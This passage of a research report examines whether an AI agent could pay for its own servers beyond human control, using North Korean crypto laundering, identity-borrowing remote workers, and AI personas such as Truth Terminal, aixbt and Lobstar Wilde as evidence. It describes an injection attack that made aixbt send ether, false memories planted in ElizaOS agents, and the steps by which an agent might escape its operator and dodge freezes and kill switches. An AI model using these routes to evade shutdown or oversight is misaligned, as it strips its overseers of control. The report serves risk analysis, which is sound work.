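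A freeze could be easier to arrange than a block on a card. Only the bank and the shops know the card number, but the hosting company can see which address paid for a server that is sending fake invoices and give that address to the issuer. The issuer can then look up every other address the wallet has paid. It still wouldn't know who the principal was, and if the agent used a new wallet for every server, freezing one would block only the money left in it.

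## North Korean laundering as a test of the controls

An agent that spreads its money over several wallets can lose one to a freeze and keep using the rest. North Korean hackers do the same with billions of dollars, and they are probably the hardest test that financial controls have had. North Korea is under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world, hardly any bank will knowingly deal with it, and tracing firms and police in many countries look for its wallets. Even so, PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that crypto theft amounts to 13% of the country's GDP.

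### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a crypto exchange in Dubai. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group sponsored by North Korea. Bybit had kept the crypto in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and several people had to sign each transfer. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* notes that many in the industry considered this one of the safest arrangements. The hackers tampered with the software that showed the signers what they were signing, so the signers unknowingly approved the theft.

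The thieves first swapped any tokens that an issuer could freeze for ether, the Ethereum blockchain's main coin, which has no issuer. They then exchanged the ether for bitcoin, largely through THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains without requiring an account. The tracing firm Chainalysis estimates that nearly $1 billion passed through THORChain and that its operators earned at least $12 million in fees, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Vụ Binance*, a Vietnamese news report. The thieves also made thousands of transfers between wallets, a tactic that Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls "flood the zone" because it gives investigators more transactions than they can check in time.

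The thieves disposed of the ether in ten days but took months to turn the proceeds into ordinary money, as Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти* reports. This required brokers who would take crypto and pay out cash or bank money. DL News reports that a partner in Hong Kong helped convert over $100 million linked to Bybit, and that Russian brokers cashed out at least $60 million in stolen crypto.

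Some of the money may also have gone through big exchanges. During the laundering, five deposit addresses at Binance, the world's largest exchange, received over $900 million from THORChain. Protos' *Binance, OKX, HTX, Bybit, Kraken cited in ICIJ scam probe* reports that the journalists who discovered this had no evidence that North Korean launderers ran the accounts, but analysts told them Binance should have realised where the money probably came from.

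Bybit got a lot of help tracing and freezing the stolen money. It offered rewards for finding the money and had paid 12 people about $4.2 million within weeks, according to The Record. The FBI published the thieves' addresses and asked crypto services to block them, and more than 28 exchanges and custodians froze some of the funds. But THORChain's operators kept processing swaps, and an exchange called eXch at first refused Bybit's requests. German authorities later shut eXch down, long after the ether had moved elsewhere.

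| Date | Still traceable | Trail lost | Frozen or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% frozen |
| April 2025 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% frozen |
| June 2025 | | | 3.8% recovered |
| August 2026 | | | $48.4 million recovered (3.3%) and $30.5 million frozen (2.1%) |

The first two rows come from BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, the third from FATF (2025), and the last from a press release by Bybit (2026), with percentages calculated from the original $1.46 billion. "Traceable" means that investigators can still identify the wallets holding the money, whether or not anyone can recover it. In March, they could trace almost 90% of the money but had stopped less than 5% from moving.

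FATF's recovery figure is probably a little too high. It matches the share that was frozen in April, and frozen money has not been recovered until it is returned to its owner. More than a year later, Bybit reported that it had recovered less than 3.8%. Bybit has since sued North Korea in Washington and obtained an injunction against the unknown people who hold some of the money. North Korea is unlikely to pay damages, but the injunction gives an exchange a legal reason to keep holding the assets it has frozen.

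### Larger thefts and disputed totals

Chainalysis counted $1.34 billion in North Korean thefts in 2024 and just over $2 billion in 2025, when the Bybit theft accounted for most of the total. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, another tracing firm, counted roughly $643 million in the first half of 2026. Most of that came from two attacks on decentralised finance services in April, $285 million from Drift and $292 million from KelpDAO.

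On 24 September hackers took about $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget, according to CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026). On 29 October they stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest crypto theft on record. Two days later the FBI attributed the Binance theft to TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts thefts in 2026, up to 30 October, at $7.4 billion. The $12.8 billion covers the years since 2017, so TRM must have counted about $5.4 billion before 2026. Chainalysis had counted $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, and Elliptic had passed $6 billion that October. Each firm has to decide which thefts were North Korean and how to price the coins, so a gap of more than a billion dollars isn't surprising. TRM and Elliptic agree much more closely on Binance, with figures of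 $6.36 billion and $6.43 billion.

All three firms sell tracing services, so they have an interest in showing that tracing works. But they also report how much money gets away, and nobody else publishes comparable figures.

### Why so much of the Binance money was frozen

The attack on Binance took months to prepare. According to Binance's account, summarised in The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026), the attackers used a tampered developer tool, a fake job interview and compromised internal AI tools to reach the systems that sign transfers. Most of the money then left in about 20 minutes. Within minutes of the attack, it was in more than 10,000 wallets.

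Stablecoins made up 54% of the stolen funds, or about $3.5 billion. The thieves rushed to swap them for coins that nobody could freeze, and converted about $786 million before the issuers acted. In total, $2.85 billion, or 44% of the stolen funds, was soon frozen or seized. Elliptic puts the comparable figure for Bybit at about 3% and attributes the difference to the stablecoins. The improvement therefore seems due more to which assets Binance held than to better policing. A thief who stole only bitcoin would have lost much less. TRM found that the $2.4 billion still in the attackers' wallets at the end of October was all in assets without an issuer.

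Some freezes don't depend on an issuer. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a security council that can intervene in an emergency, and the council also froze some of the Binance money. It had frozen $75 million after the KelpDAO theft in April. The thieves changed their route almost immediately after that freeze, according to ABC Money's *North Korea Has Stolen More Crypto in 18 Months Than Most Nations* (2026).

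Tether froze $378.7 million of the stolen USDT on the Tron blockchain, but the thieves moved another $242 million in two days. The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026) cites an independent analyst who found that they lost about $22 million of this, or 9%, to fees, poor exchange rates and price changes. The loss on swaps through THORChain was about 12%. Such losses would ruin an honest trader, but the thieves could absorb them because they had paid nothing for the coins.

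The FBI again asked THORChain's operators to block the stolen money. Chad Barraford, a co-founder, replied that they had no information that wasn't already public, and he didn't promise to block anything. He has said that the system isn't designed to block individual wallets or transactions. On the day of the FBI's request, THORChain mistakenly refunded a deposit of 10 ether (a little over $20,000) twice, which triggered an emergency pause that stopped everyone, including the hackers, from using most of the network. So the operators can stop the launderers, but apparently only by stopping everyone else too. Barraford claims that 98% of the trading is legitimate and that closing THORChain would "barely inconvenience" the criminals.

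By 26 November, over $600 million of the stolen crypto had passed through THORChain, according to CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain*, though Elliptic cautions that some of it may have passed through more than once. Another $342 million had gone through coinjoins, which combine several people's bitcoin payments into one transaction, making it hard to match senders with recipients. A pseudonymous developer called Kruw arranged nearly all of these coinjoins. Kruw's service is a very narrow chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's terms, but Kruw never takes custody of the money, and no authority had closed the service.

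Governments and courts also acted within weeks. On 12 November the US Justice Department announced that a court had allowed it to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion (*US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen*, The Korea Times, 2026). This was part of the money already frozen, and a judge must still decide who has a valid claim to it, so the CBS News headline *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* is premature. A court in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion. The order covers assets held at exchanges but can't stop transfers from wallets the thieves control (*Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, UA.News).

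On 20 November Elliptic could still link $2.35 billion to the thieves' wallets. More than $1.2 billion was neither in those wallets nor frozen. The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026) reports that Elliptic believes very little had been cashed out, so mixing and falling prices may explain much of the gap. Elliptic expects the thieves to spend months selling through brokers and Chinese laundering networks, as they did after the Bybit hack. The traceable share of the Bybit money fell by 20 percentage points in a single month, so the November figures for Binance may overstate how much will still be traceable in a year.

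### Huione, the Cambodian conglomerate

Brokers have sent the crypto they buy to Huione Group, the Cambodian conglomerate behind the freeze-resistant stablecoin. The group included a payment company, Huione Pay. Investigators have also linked the group to Huione Guarantee, an online marketplace where scammers could hire launderers, but the group denies any tie.

Huione allegedly laundered $4 billion, of which FATF attributes at least $37 million (about 0.9%) to North Korean thefts. Most of the group's criminal business apparently came from online investment scams, so North Korea could use a laundering system that other criminals had already paid for.

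FinCEN named Huione a "primary money laundering concern" in May 2025 and proposed cutting it off from American banks. The final rule, which took effect on 17 November 2025, bars US financial institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for the group. A bank holds these accounts for a foreign institution so that the institution can make payments in dollars.

The effect on crypto was slower. CoinGeek's *Crypto's role in pig butchering scams laid bare in new ICIJ report* says investigative journalists found that at least $408 million flowed from Huione to Binance accounts between July 2024 and July 2025, while court-appointed monitors were supervising Binance following its guilty plea over money-laundering failures. Accounts at another exchange, OKX, received more than $161 million after FinCEN's announcement in May. Binance replied that it can't block incoming deposits and investigates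 customers who deal with Huione, and OKX said it had restricted the relevant accounts before FinCEN acted. The May announcement was a public warning but only a proposed rule, so receiving the money didn't necessarily break it.

Action against one company may simply send its customers to another. A North Korea specialist quoted in RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) describes proceeds moving through organised crime, human intermediaries and cash, where investigators cannot trace them on the blockchain.

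### Working under a borrowed name

North Korea also sends out programmers who get ordinary remote jobs under false names and pass most of their wages to the government. They directly test KYC checks, because their employers and payment companies usually asked for identification.

A typical North Korean worker lives in China or Russia and applies for an American programming job with a stolen or rented American identity. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet connection. The employer pays the wages into an account in the stolen or rented name, or in the accomplice's, and the money is then sent abroad. Some workers have used AI to pretend they were in another country, according to Fortune (2025).

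Christina Chapman kept dozens of these laptops at her home in Arizona. According to US prosecutors, her scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Some of the wages went directly into her bank accounts. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors also accused a Ukrainian man, Oleksandr Didenko, of managing as many as 871 "proxy" identities, with accounts at three American hiring platforms and three money-transfer firms, so that workers could rent accounts that had already passed the checks.

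The sums are much smaller than the thefts but steadier. An American indictment from December 2024 accuses 14 North Koreans of earning at least $88 million over about six years, partly from wages and partly by extorting employers. Their managers allegedly told each worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month. In 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned the Chinyong Information Technology Cooperation Company, which it believed to have thousands of such workers around the world. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance Helped US Gov. Recover $4.4M From North Korean Hackers* (2023) reports that Binance helped to seize $4.4 million in connection with the case. International Business Times' *Binance Helps US Officials Freeze $4.4M Linked To N. Korean Cybercrime Syndicates* adds that Binance had frozen the accounts more than a year before the public sanctions notice.

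Most of the documents in these cases were probably good enough to pass an honest check. KnowBe4, an American security training company, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. The company noticed only when the new employee's laptop began to load malicious software.

A bank can confirm that Jane Smith exists and has a clean record without knowing who writes the code that earns her salary. An AI agent could exploit the same gap, and remote programming is one of the jobs it does best. It would still need someone to supply the name and perhaps a face for the interview. In the American cases, that helper was the weak point because police could reach Chapman at home more easily than a programmer in China or Russia.

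### An agent with no state behind it

North Korea has some advantages that an AI agent acting alone would lack. Its hackers live where no foreign police force can arrest them, while an agent usually runs on a server that somebody can switch off. North Korea has also worked with its brokers for years, and they might hesitate to cheat a government. A broker who took $50,000 in bitcoin from an agent and paid out nothing would have little to fear, because the agent could not easily report the theft to the police.

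North Korea can also wait to launder what it steals. The Bitget thieves left their bitcoin alone for about six weeks before they began to launder it. On 20 November the 18,720 bitcoin stolen directly from Binance still hadn't moved. An agent can't wait that long if it has to pay its hosting company next week.

Agents may not be able to make up for this with speed, because the launderers are already fast. By 9 November they had been creating a new wallet every 30 seconds and making a transaction every 10 seconds. Some observers concluded that AI must be involved. COINTURK's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı* gives Elliptic's reasons for disagreeing. When a transfer failed, the software often sent the same one again, whereas an AI agent could have worked out why it had failed and tried another route. The evidence pointed to ordinary scripts that people had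 written and supervised. Elliptic couldn't tell whether people or software had chosen the services.

So an agent's advantage would probably be adaptability more than speed. If one exchange started rejecting its deposits, the agent could switch to another within seconds. Running more copies wouldn't help much with creating wallets, since a simple script had already spread the Binance money over tens of thousands of them. Copies might be more useful for work that still takes North Korea months and a lot of staff, such as posing as a recruiter or negotiating with dozens of small brokers at once.

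The biggest difference between North Korea and an AI agent is how much money each needs. North Korea has to find buyers for billions of dollars in stolen crypto, and few brokers can handle that much without attracting attention. An agent that wants a $200 server would need only about $227, even if it lost 12% in laundering as the thieves did on THORChain, and the FBI would not list its wallet in an alert. An agent could also afford to disguise its transfers. The Binance launderers created at least six joke currencies to make transfers look like trading profits, and Voice of America's *Elliptic analytics say North Korea launders stolen Binance funds* puts the cost at about $90 each. If the hosting company accepts crypto, the agent doesn't need a broker.

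The controls have clearly delayed North Korea and cost it money. After Bybit the thieves needed months to cash out, and after Binance they lost 44% of what they had stolen. But they kept about $3.3 billion, more than twice the amount stolen from Bybit, and there is no sign that either freeze has stopped them from planning another theft. A delay of several months hardly matters to a weapons programme that runs for decades, but it could matter a great deal to an agent that has to pay for its server in ordinary money at the end of the month, if someone has noticed the agent and is looking for its wallet.

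## AI personas that hold crypto wealth

A few AI personas have held crypto worth far more than a server costs. Strangers gave them most of it, and none of it was stolen. Each persona is a language model that posts on social media under its own name, with a wallet address that somebody publishes for it. The best known is Truth Terminal, whose tokens passed $1 million in value in October 2024.

### Truth Terminal

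Truth Terminal was a side project of Andy Ayrey, whom Helm describes in The Information as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. Ayrey had let two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model talk to each other around the clock, and they produced a mock religion based on goatse, an obscene internet image. He then further trained Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, on conversations with Claude. In June 2024 he connected it to an X account. The model writes a command containing a post, and a program publishes the post.

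Andy Ayrey partly controlled what the AI model Truth Terminal posted. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that he filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the model replied to. In a CIP interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says he selects among the model's possible continuations and steers it towards the more novel ones. DL News reports that Ayrey claims to have deleted only two posts, but he would rarely need to delete text he had already selected.

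In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with the bot and offered it money. It replied with a wish list that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen agreed to $50,000 and sent about 0.87 bitcoin, according to the Daily Dot. The bot had posted the payment address with the word "reflections" added to the end, and Ayrey had to correct it, according to the newsletter Moneycessity.

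Ayrey had also created the bitcoin wallet. Whoever controlled it soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets, and the Daily Dot couldn't tell whether the bot had any access to the original wallet. Andreessen later called the payment an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator, but legally it was probably an ordinary gift to Ayrey.

### The GOAT token

A meme coin is a crypto token with no business behind it, whose price depends on how much attention it gets. Websites such as Pump.fun let anyone create one in minutes. On 10 October, Truth Terminal posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. *Truth Terminal*, an online reconstruction, shows that about an hour later somebody on X pointed the bot to a new coin of the same name (GOAT). Two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin, and within 12 minutes it did.

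Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* corrects the story, which many people believed, that the AI had created the coin itself. Nobody has publicly identified the person who created it. Ayrey denies any involvement, though Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something similar.

| | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| The grant | Wrote a wish list and posted a faulty address | Ayrey created the wallet and corrected the address, and Andreessen paid |
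| The coin | Invented the name and endorsed the coin when asked | An unknown person created it, Ayrey asked about it, and traders bought it |
| The holdings | Posted a wallet address | Strangers sent tokens, and Ayrey kept or sold them |

The model's posts influenced prices. On 21 October it briefly endorsed another coin, which rose 30% within hours, and the reconstruction concludes that AI can manipulate markets. But Ayrey could have held back any of these posts. Buyers also cared a great deal about who had written them. When somebody wrongly inferred from a spelling mistake that Truth Terminal was a person, GOAT's price fell sharply.

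### What the holdings were worth

By late October, Truth Terminal's wallet contained about 1.93 million GOAT, worth just over $1 million at $0.52 each and about $1.6 million at that month's high of $0.85. Anyone can send tokens to a public address without the owner's consent, and many people did so to publicize their own coins. Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that by January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token, worth $43 million on paper.

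More than $25 million of the $43 million was in a single token, BORI. Selling a large holding of a meme coin can destroy its price, so Ayrey sold 15 million Fartcoin privately to a buyer who was supposed to keep them for the long term. Jakobson quotes Ayrey's condition that they be "held responsibly" in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. About 5 million Fartcoin, worth $7.4 million at the time, stayed in the wallet. The $43 million valuation is almost two years old and doesn't show what the holdings would fetch in late 2026.

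The gifts could also leave Ayrey owing millions in tax on tokens that he couldn't sell, if a tax office treated them as his income at their market price. His lawyers therefore looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him liable for the tax.

A model can't own anything, so holding the wealth for it required a legal entity. In a post cited by IQ.wiki, Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to an entity such as a trust. By January 2025 he had settled on a foundation, and the project had a council to help guide it. This plan is much more conventional than a company without members because people remain in charge. It could shift the tax and the risk of lawsuits from Ayrey to the foundation, but a person would still hold the wallet's keys.

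### aixbt

Many people tried to trick Truth Terminal into sending them money by hiding instructions in their messages. Lazar calls this pointless, since the model could only act through Ayrey. Some later personas could make payments themselves.

The AI persona aixbt posts about crypto markets on X. Marino and Juels write that a command injection attack in 2025 caused it to send $100,000 worth of ether to the attacker. Its maintainer, who uses the name rxbt, gave a slightly different account at the time, saying that somebody had broken into the dashboard the team used to run the agent and queued two false replies. These made it send 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The sums are close enough that both accounts could describe the same loss.

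The difference in cause matters more, because better training of the model wouldn't have stopped an attacker who got into the dashboard, which is closer to stealing an employee's password. If the attacker instead fooled the model with a message, anyone on X could have tried the same. The maintainer's version is more specific, but a maintainer has a reason to prefer it. Nobody seems to have reported recovering the ether.

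### Lobstar Wilde

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 of SOL, the main coin of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR, arranged for its fees to go to the agent's wallet and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. As with Truth Terminal, most of the agent's wealth came from people who wanted to profit from its name.

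Two days later, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, which he blamed on a lobster. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR, apparently all it had of that token.

Accounts of the loss differ:

- HodlFM gives the tokens' market value at the time as $441,788, or 0.84 cents each.
- The agent itself, Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* and ForkLog put it at about $250,000, or 0.48 cents each.
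- Marino and Juels give $450,000.
- The recipient got only about $40,000 from selling tokens.

The first three figures probably reflect different moments. HodlFM reports that the value of the whole LOBSTAR supply fell to about $600,000 after the recipient's sale and then recovered to more than $8 million. On those figures, the agent's 5% was worth roughly $30,000 at the bottom and $400,000 after the recovery. The $40,000 is the best measure of what somebody could get by selling the tokens quickly. Marino and Juels also write that the incident raised the price of SOL by 32%, but Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR (~$442K, ~5% supply)* (2026) shows that LOBSTAR rose, not SOL.

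The cause is also uncertain. Finance Magnates reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. Observers blamed a misplaced decimal point. But the agent posted that it had wanted to send four dollars and had accidentally sent its "entire holdings". A payment multiplied by exactly 1,000 is unlikely to equal the agent's whole balance, so the agent may have misread its balance or given a command that sends everything.

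There was no sign that anyone reversed the transfer. The agent went back to offering people about $500 in LOBSTAR for completing tasks. A spending cap would probably have stopped the payment, but a cap in dollars is awkward for a token whose price can change more than tenfold in a day. A limit on the number of tokens per payment would have been simpler.

### Automation and autonomy

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists among the common misconceptions about AI and crypto the idea that a persona with its own money is independent. Several of its authors work for crypto companies, so they have little reason to understate what a wallet can do.

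"Autonomous" has two meanings. AI researchers call an agent autonomous if it acts on what it has perceived and learned instead of following fixed rules (intelligence autonomy). Crypto developers call a program autonomous if nobody can easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down (execution autonomy). Modern AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but usually little execution autonomy, because whoever runs their servers can switch them off.

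A wallet lets the agent pay without waiting for a person to approve, but it doesn't make the agent more intelligent or protect the servers. Banks and card companies can offer the same automation. A blockchain also treats a payment from an agent like a payment from anybody else.

Truth Terminal, the richest of these personas, fell short of this standard because it didn't even have automated payments. Lobstar Wilde did, and one message from a stranger triggered a very expensive one. But Pash could still have switched Lobstar Wilde off, however much was in its wallet.

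### Putting the keys in sealed hardware

Some developers want to give agents execution autonomy as well. Their main tool is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a computer chip designed to stop the computer's owner from reading or changing the program it runs. The chip can also sign a certificate identifying the program that is running.

ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building crypto agents, has partnered with Oasis, a blockchain network whose machines contain sealed hardware called trusted execution environments (TEEs). Marino and Juels describe the partnership as a way for developers to run "trustless" agents, meaning that users shouldn't have to trust the developer. If an agent creates its wallet key inside a TEE, its developer never sees the key. Marino and Juels fear that nobody could then identify or disable the agent.

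How far the claim holds depends on which kind of protection one means. Allen and colleagues distinguish three.

Confidentiality means that nobody can read the agent's secrets, including the key. The hardware can provide this, but only if the program has no function that exports the key and the developer can't install an update that adds one. The certificate alone isn't enough to confirm this, so somebody also has to read the program's code. Researchers have also extracted secrets from several kinds of sealed hardware, especially when they had physical access to the machine.

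Integrity means that nobody can alter the program or its data. The machine's owner can get around the seal with a rollback attack, interrupting the agent and restarting it from an earlier saved state so that it forgets everything since. An agent might pay $200 for a server, lose its memory of the payment and pay again, unless it checked the blockchain, which would still show the first payment. A group of machines can guard against this by keeping a shared count of the agent's latest state. Blockchains can do this too, but Allen and colleagues cite research finding that developers often connect the sealed program to the blockchain incorrectly, and that doing it properly can slow the system down considerably.

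Availability means the agent keeps running. A TEE doesn't provide this, because the machine's owner can unplug it. A network such as Oasis could in principle let another machine take over, which is the best argument for the stronger claim. But if the agent relies on a commercial language model outside the network, the model's provider can still cut the agent off.

Sealed hardware also can't improve the agent's judgement. Researchers have planted false memories in ElizaOS agents and induced them to make unauthorised payments. A TEE can stop the machine's owner from planting such memories and can check that a message really came from X, but it can't verify the message's claims, such as whether the uncle has tetanus. Lobstar Wilde could have made the same transfer while running in sealed hardware.

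The makers of a sealed agent may well be right that they don't control its keys, but switching off its machines would still stop it. That might lock up the money for good, unless it was in a stablecoin whose issuer could freeze and replace it. Victims might be worse off than if the maker held the keys. A court could order Ayrey to hand over tokens from Truth Terminal's wallet, but the maker of a sealed agent could truthfully reply that it has no key, as the wallet company Nunchuk did in Canada.

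### Who answers for each persona

The answers below about tax and lawsuits are inferences from who controls the money and the software, as are most of the answers about aixbt, whose arrangements are less well known.

| | Truth Terminal | aixbt | Lobstar Wilde | An ElizaOS agent on Oasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | Ayrey, until a legal entity takes over | Its team or a wallet provider, though the agent could trigger payments | The agent's software, which Pash set up | The sealed program, if its maker left no way to export them |
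| Who pays for the servers? | Ayrey, perhaps from the grant | Its team | Pash | The developer, or the agent's wallet if the program allows it |
| Who can switch it off? | Ayrey | Its team | Pash | The network's hosts together, or the supplier of its model |
| Who owes the tax? | Probably Ayrey, or the foundation once it owns the tokens | Probably whoever owns the wallet | Probably Pash | Unclear, perhaps the developer |
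| Who could be sued? | Ayrey or the foundation | Its team | Pash | The developer, if a victim can find them |

Ayrey and Pash were open about their roles, so nobody needs a bank's records to find them. The hardest person to trace in the Truth Terminal case is whoever created GOAT, a human who used a crypto wallet without an AI persona.

### What would have to change

Blockworks' *Crypto's final use case* describes how an agent running on OpenClaw, the software behind Lobstar Wilde, could escape its operator. People often run OpenClaw agents on their own computers, and many of these agents hold the keys to crypto wallets. If an agent used the money to rent servers in several places, nobody could turn it off by unplugging one computer.

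Among other things, the agent would need hosts that accept its crypto without an account in its operator's name. Networks already exist in which people rent out their own graphics processors, and Allen and colleagues expect small jobs, such as running an existing model, to be cheaper there than in an ordinary data centre. Running a persona that mostly writes posts is a small job of this kind. These networks are less suited to training a large model, because the machines have to exchange huge amounts of data over the public internet.

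It would also need a model it could take with it. An agent that uses GPT or Claude over the internet depends on OpenAI or Anthropic for everything it does. Truth Terminal runs on a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a cheap hard drive. But somebody would have to give the agent access to the file, and Ayrey has no obvious reason to do so.

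Copies of an AI persona would have to share a key and a memory so that they didn't spend the same money twice or follow contradictory plans. Nobody else could have the key or the right to change the software, or that person would still be in control.

Finally, the agent would need money that its hosts accept. Suppose a machine that can run the model costs $2,000 a month. The $40,000 that a stranger got from Lobstar Wilde's mistake would pay for one machine for 20 months, or five machines for 4 months. The $43 million in Truth Terminal's wallet would theoretically last much longer, but a host is unlikely to accept BORI, so the agent would have to sell it first.

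Each of these pieces is plausible, and the person most likely to combine them is someone who wants an agent that can't be stopped. That person might still be liable for it, as the conviction of one of Tornado Cash's developers suggests.

An AI agent would also be easier to stop than Tornado Cash. The computers that maintain a blockchain run its contracts as part of their normal work, but today's blockchains can't run a large language model, so the agent would have to pay hosts every month. Denton's kill switch might work on this kind of agent roughly as he describes. If an issuer froze the stablecoins the agent used to pay its hosts, and the agent had no other money they would accept, they would shut off its servers when the next bill came due.

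## Gift cards, prepaid balances, credits and barter

If an issuer froze all of an agent's stablecoins, the agent could keep running as long as it got computing power some other way. It needs computers, online services and occasionally a person to do something physical, and money is the most convenient way to get them but not the only one. Gift cards, prepaid balances, game credits and cloud credits also hold value, and people often get them without proving their identity.

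Most of the evidence on gift cards, prepaid balances, credits and barter concerns human criminals, who usually want cash. An agent would rather have computing power, so it would value the same things differently. A thief might prefer a gift card to a stolen cloud account because the card is easier to sell, but an agent can run on the cloud account.

| | Identity check | Legal limit without a check | Use for computing power | Usual resale discount | Who can cancel it |
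|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store gift card | Usually none | US: $2,000 per card on any day. EU: often outside the rules | Poor | Often 10–30% | The store |
| Prepaid Visa or Mastercard | None for small amounts | US: $1,000, with conditions. EU: €150, and €50 per online payment | Fair, if the hosting company accepts it | Usually smaller, because most shops take it | The issuing bank |
| Game or platform credit | Often only an e-mail address | US: as for store cards. Otherwise mostly the platform's own limits | Very poor | Varies widely | The platform |
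| Cloud or AI-model credit | An account, and often a card | Mostly the provider's own limits | Direct | No open market, because the terms usually forbid resale | The provider |
| Stolen cloud or AI account | The provider checked the victim | Illegal at any value | Direct, until somebody notices | Probably large | The provider or the victim |
| Exchange of work | None | No specific limit | Direct, if the other agent has some to offer | Not applicable | Either agent can stop, but nobody can reverse finished work |

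There are no official statistics on resale prices, so the discounts are rough.

### Gift cards and prepaid cards

A store gift card works at one retailer or chain, and whoever has the code can spend it. US regulators call such cards closed-loop prepaid access. According to FinCEN's *Frequently asked questions regarding prepaid access*, the rules on prepaid programmes don't cover closed-loop cards limited to $2,000 on any day. A shop that sells the cards can also stay outside the rules if it has reasonable policies to avoid selling one person more than $10,000 of prepaid access in a day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Treasury Department issues final rule on prepaid* (2011). Reselling a card doesn't change the original seller's duties, according to what appears to be FinCEN guidance copied on regalert.today.

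An open-loop card, such as a prepaid Visa card, works almost anywhere. FinCEN's prepaid access rule exempts these cards up to $1,000, but only if they can't be used abroad, can't send money between users, and can't be topped up except through banks and similar institutions. An agent couldn't use an exempt card to pay a foreign hosting company. For programmes the rule covers, the provider or seller needs procedures to verify the identity of whoever obtains the card, as McDermott's *FinCEN Issues Final Rules and Interpretive Guidance Relating to Prepaid Access* describes.

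The EU's limits are much lower. An anonymous prepaid card can hold at most €150, and an online payment of more than €50 requires identification, so the card couldn't pay for the developer's $200 server in a single payment. The EU's rules on electronic money usually don't cover a gift card that works only at one chain.

The European Commission wanted to end the exemption for anonymous cards in its new anti-money-laundering regulation. Retailers objected in EuroCommerce's *Will low value gift cards survive the anti money laundering regulation* (2023), arguing that the cards protect privacy and help people with little access to banks. The final regulation, which applies from July 2027, keeps an exemption for low-risk products up to €150, according to the prepaid company epay.

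These forms of value are harder to turn into computing power than to obtain. An Amazon gift card can't buy time on Amazon's cloud. It can buy a laptop, but a person would have to unpack it and plug it in. Microsoft doesn't accept prepaid cards at sign-up for its cloud service, Azure. Cloud companies refuse these cards mainly to avoid unpaid bills, but this also shuts out an agent whose only money is on an anonymous card.

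Gift cards might be more useful to an agent for paying people. The agent can send a code by e-mail, and someone who shops at the store anyway loses little by taking it instead of cash.

Scams show how much money can move through gift cards. People reported giving scammers nearly $245 million in gift cards between 2018 and late 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2020). Typically, somebody posing as a government official or a relative told the victim to buy cards in a shop and read out the numbers. In 2023 alone, reported losses on gift cards and reload cards were about $217 million.

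That is a lot of money for an agent but a small part of all fraud. The total in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* covers all payment methods. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that credit cards were the most common way to pay scammers that year, while bank payments caused the largest losses. So scammers still take most of their money through channels with identity checks, probably because a single bank transfer can move $50,000, which is more than a gift card can.

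A store can cancel a gift card without knowing who has the code, but it has to learn about the fraud before someone spends the balance, which may happen within minutes. In this respect a gift card is a bit like a stablecoin with a freeze function, except that it works in far fewer places.

### Game credits and cloud credits

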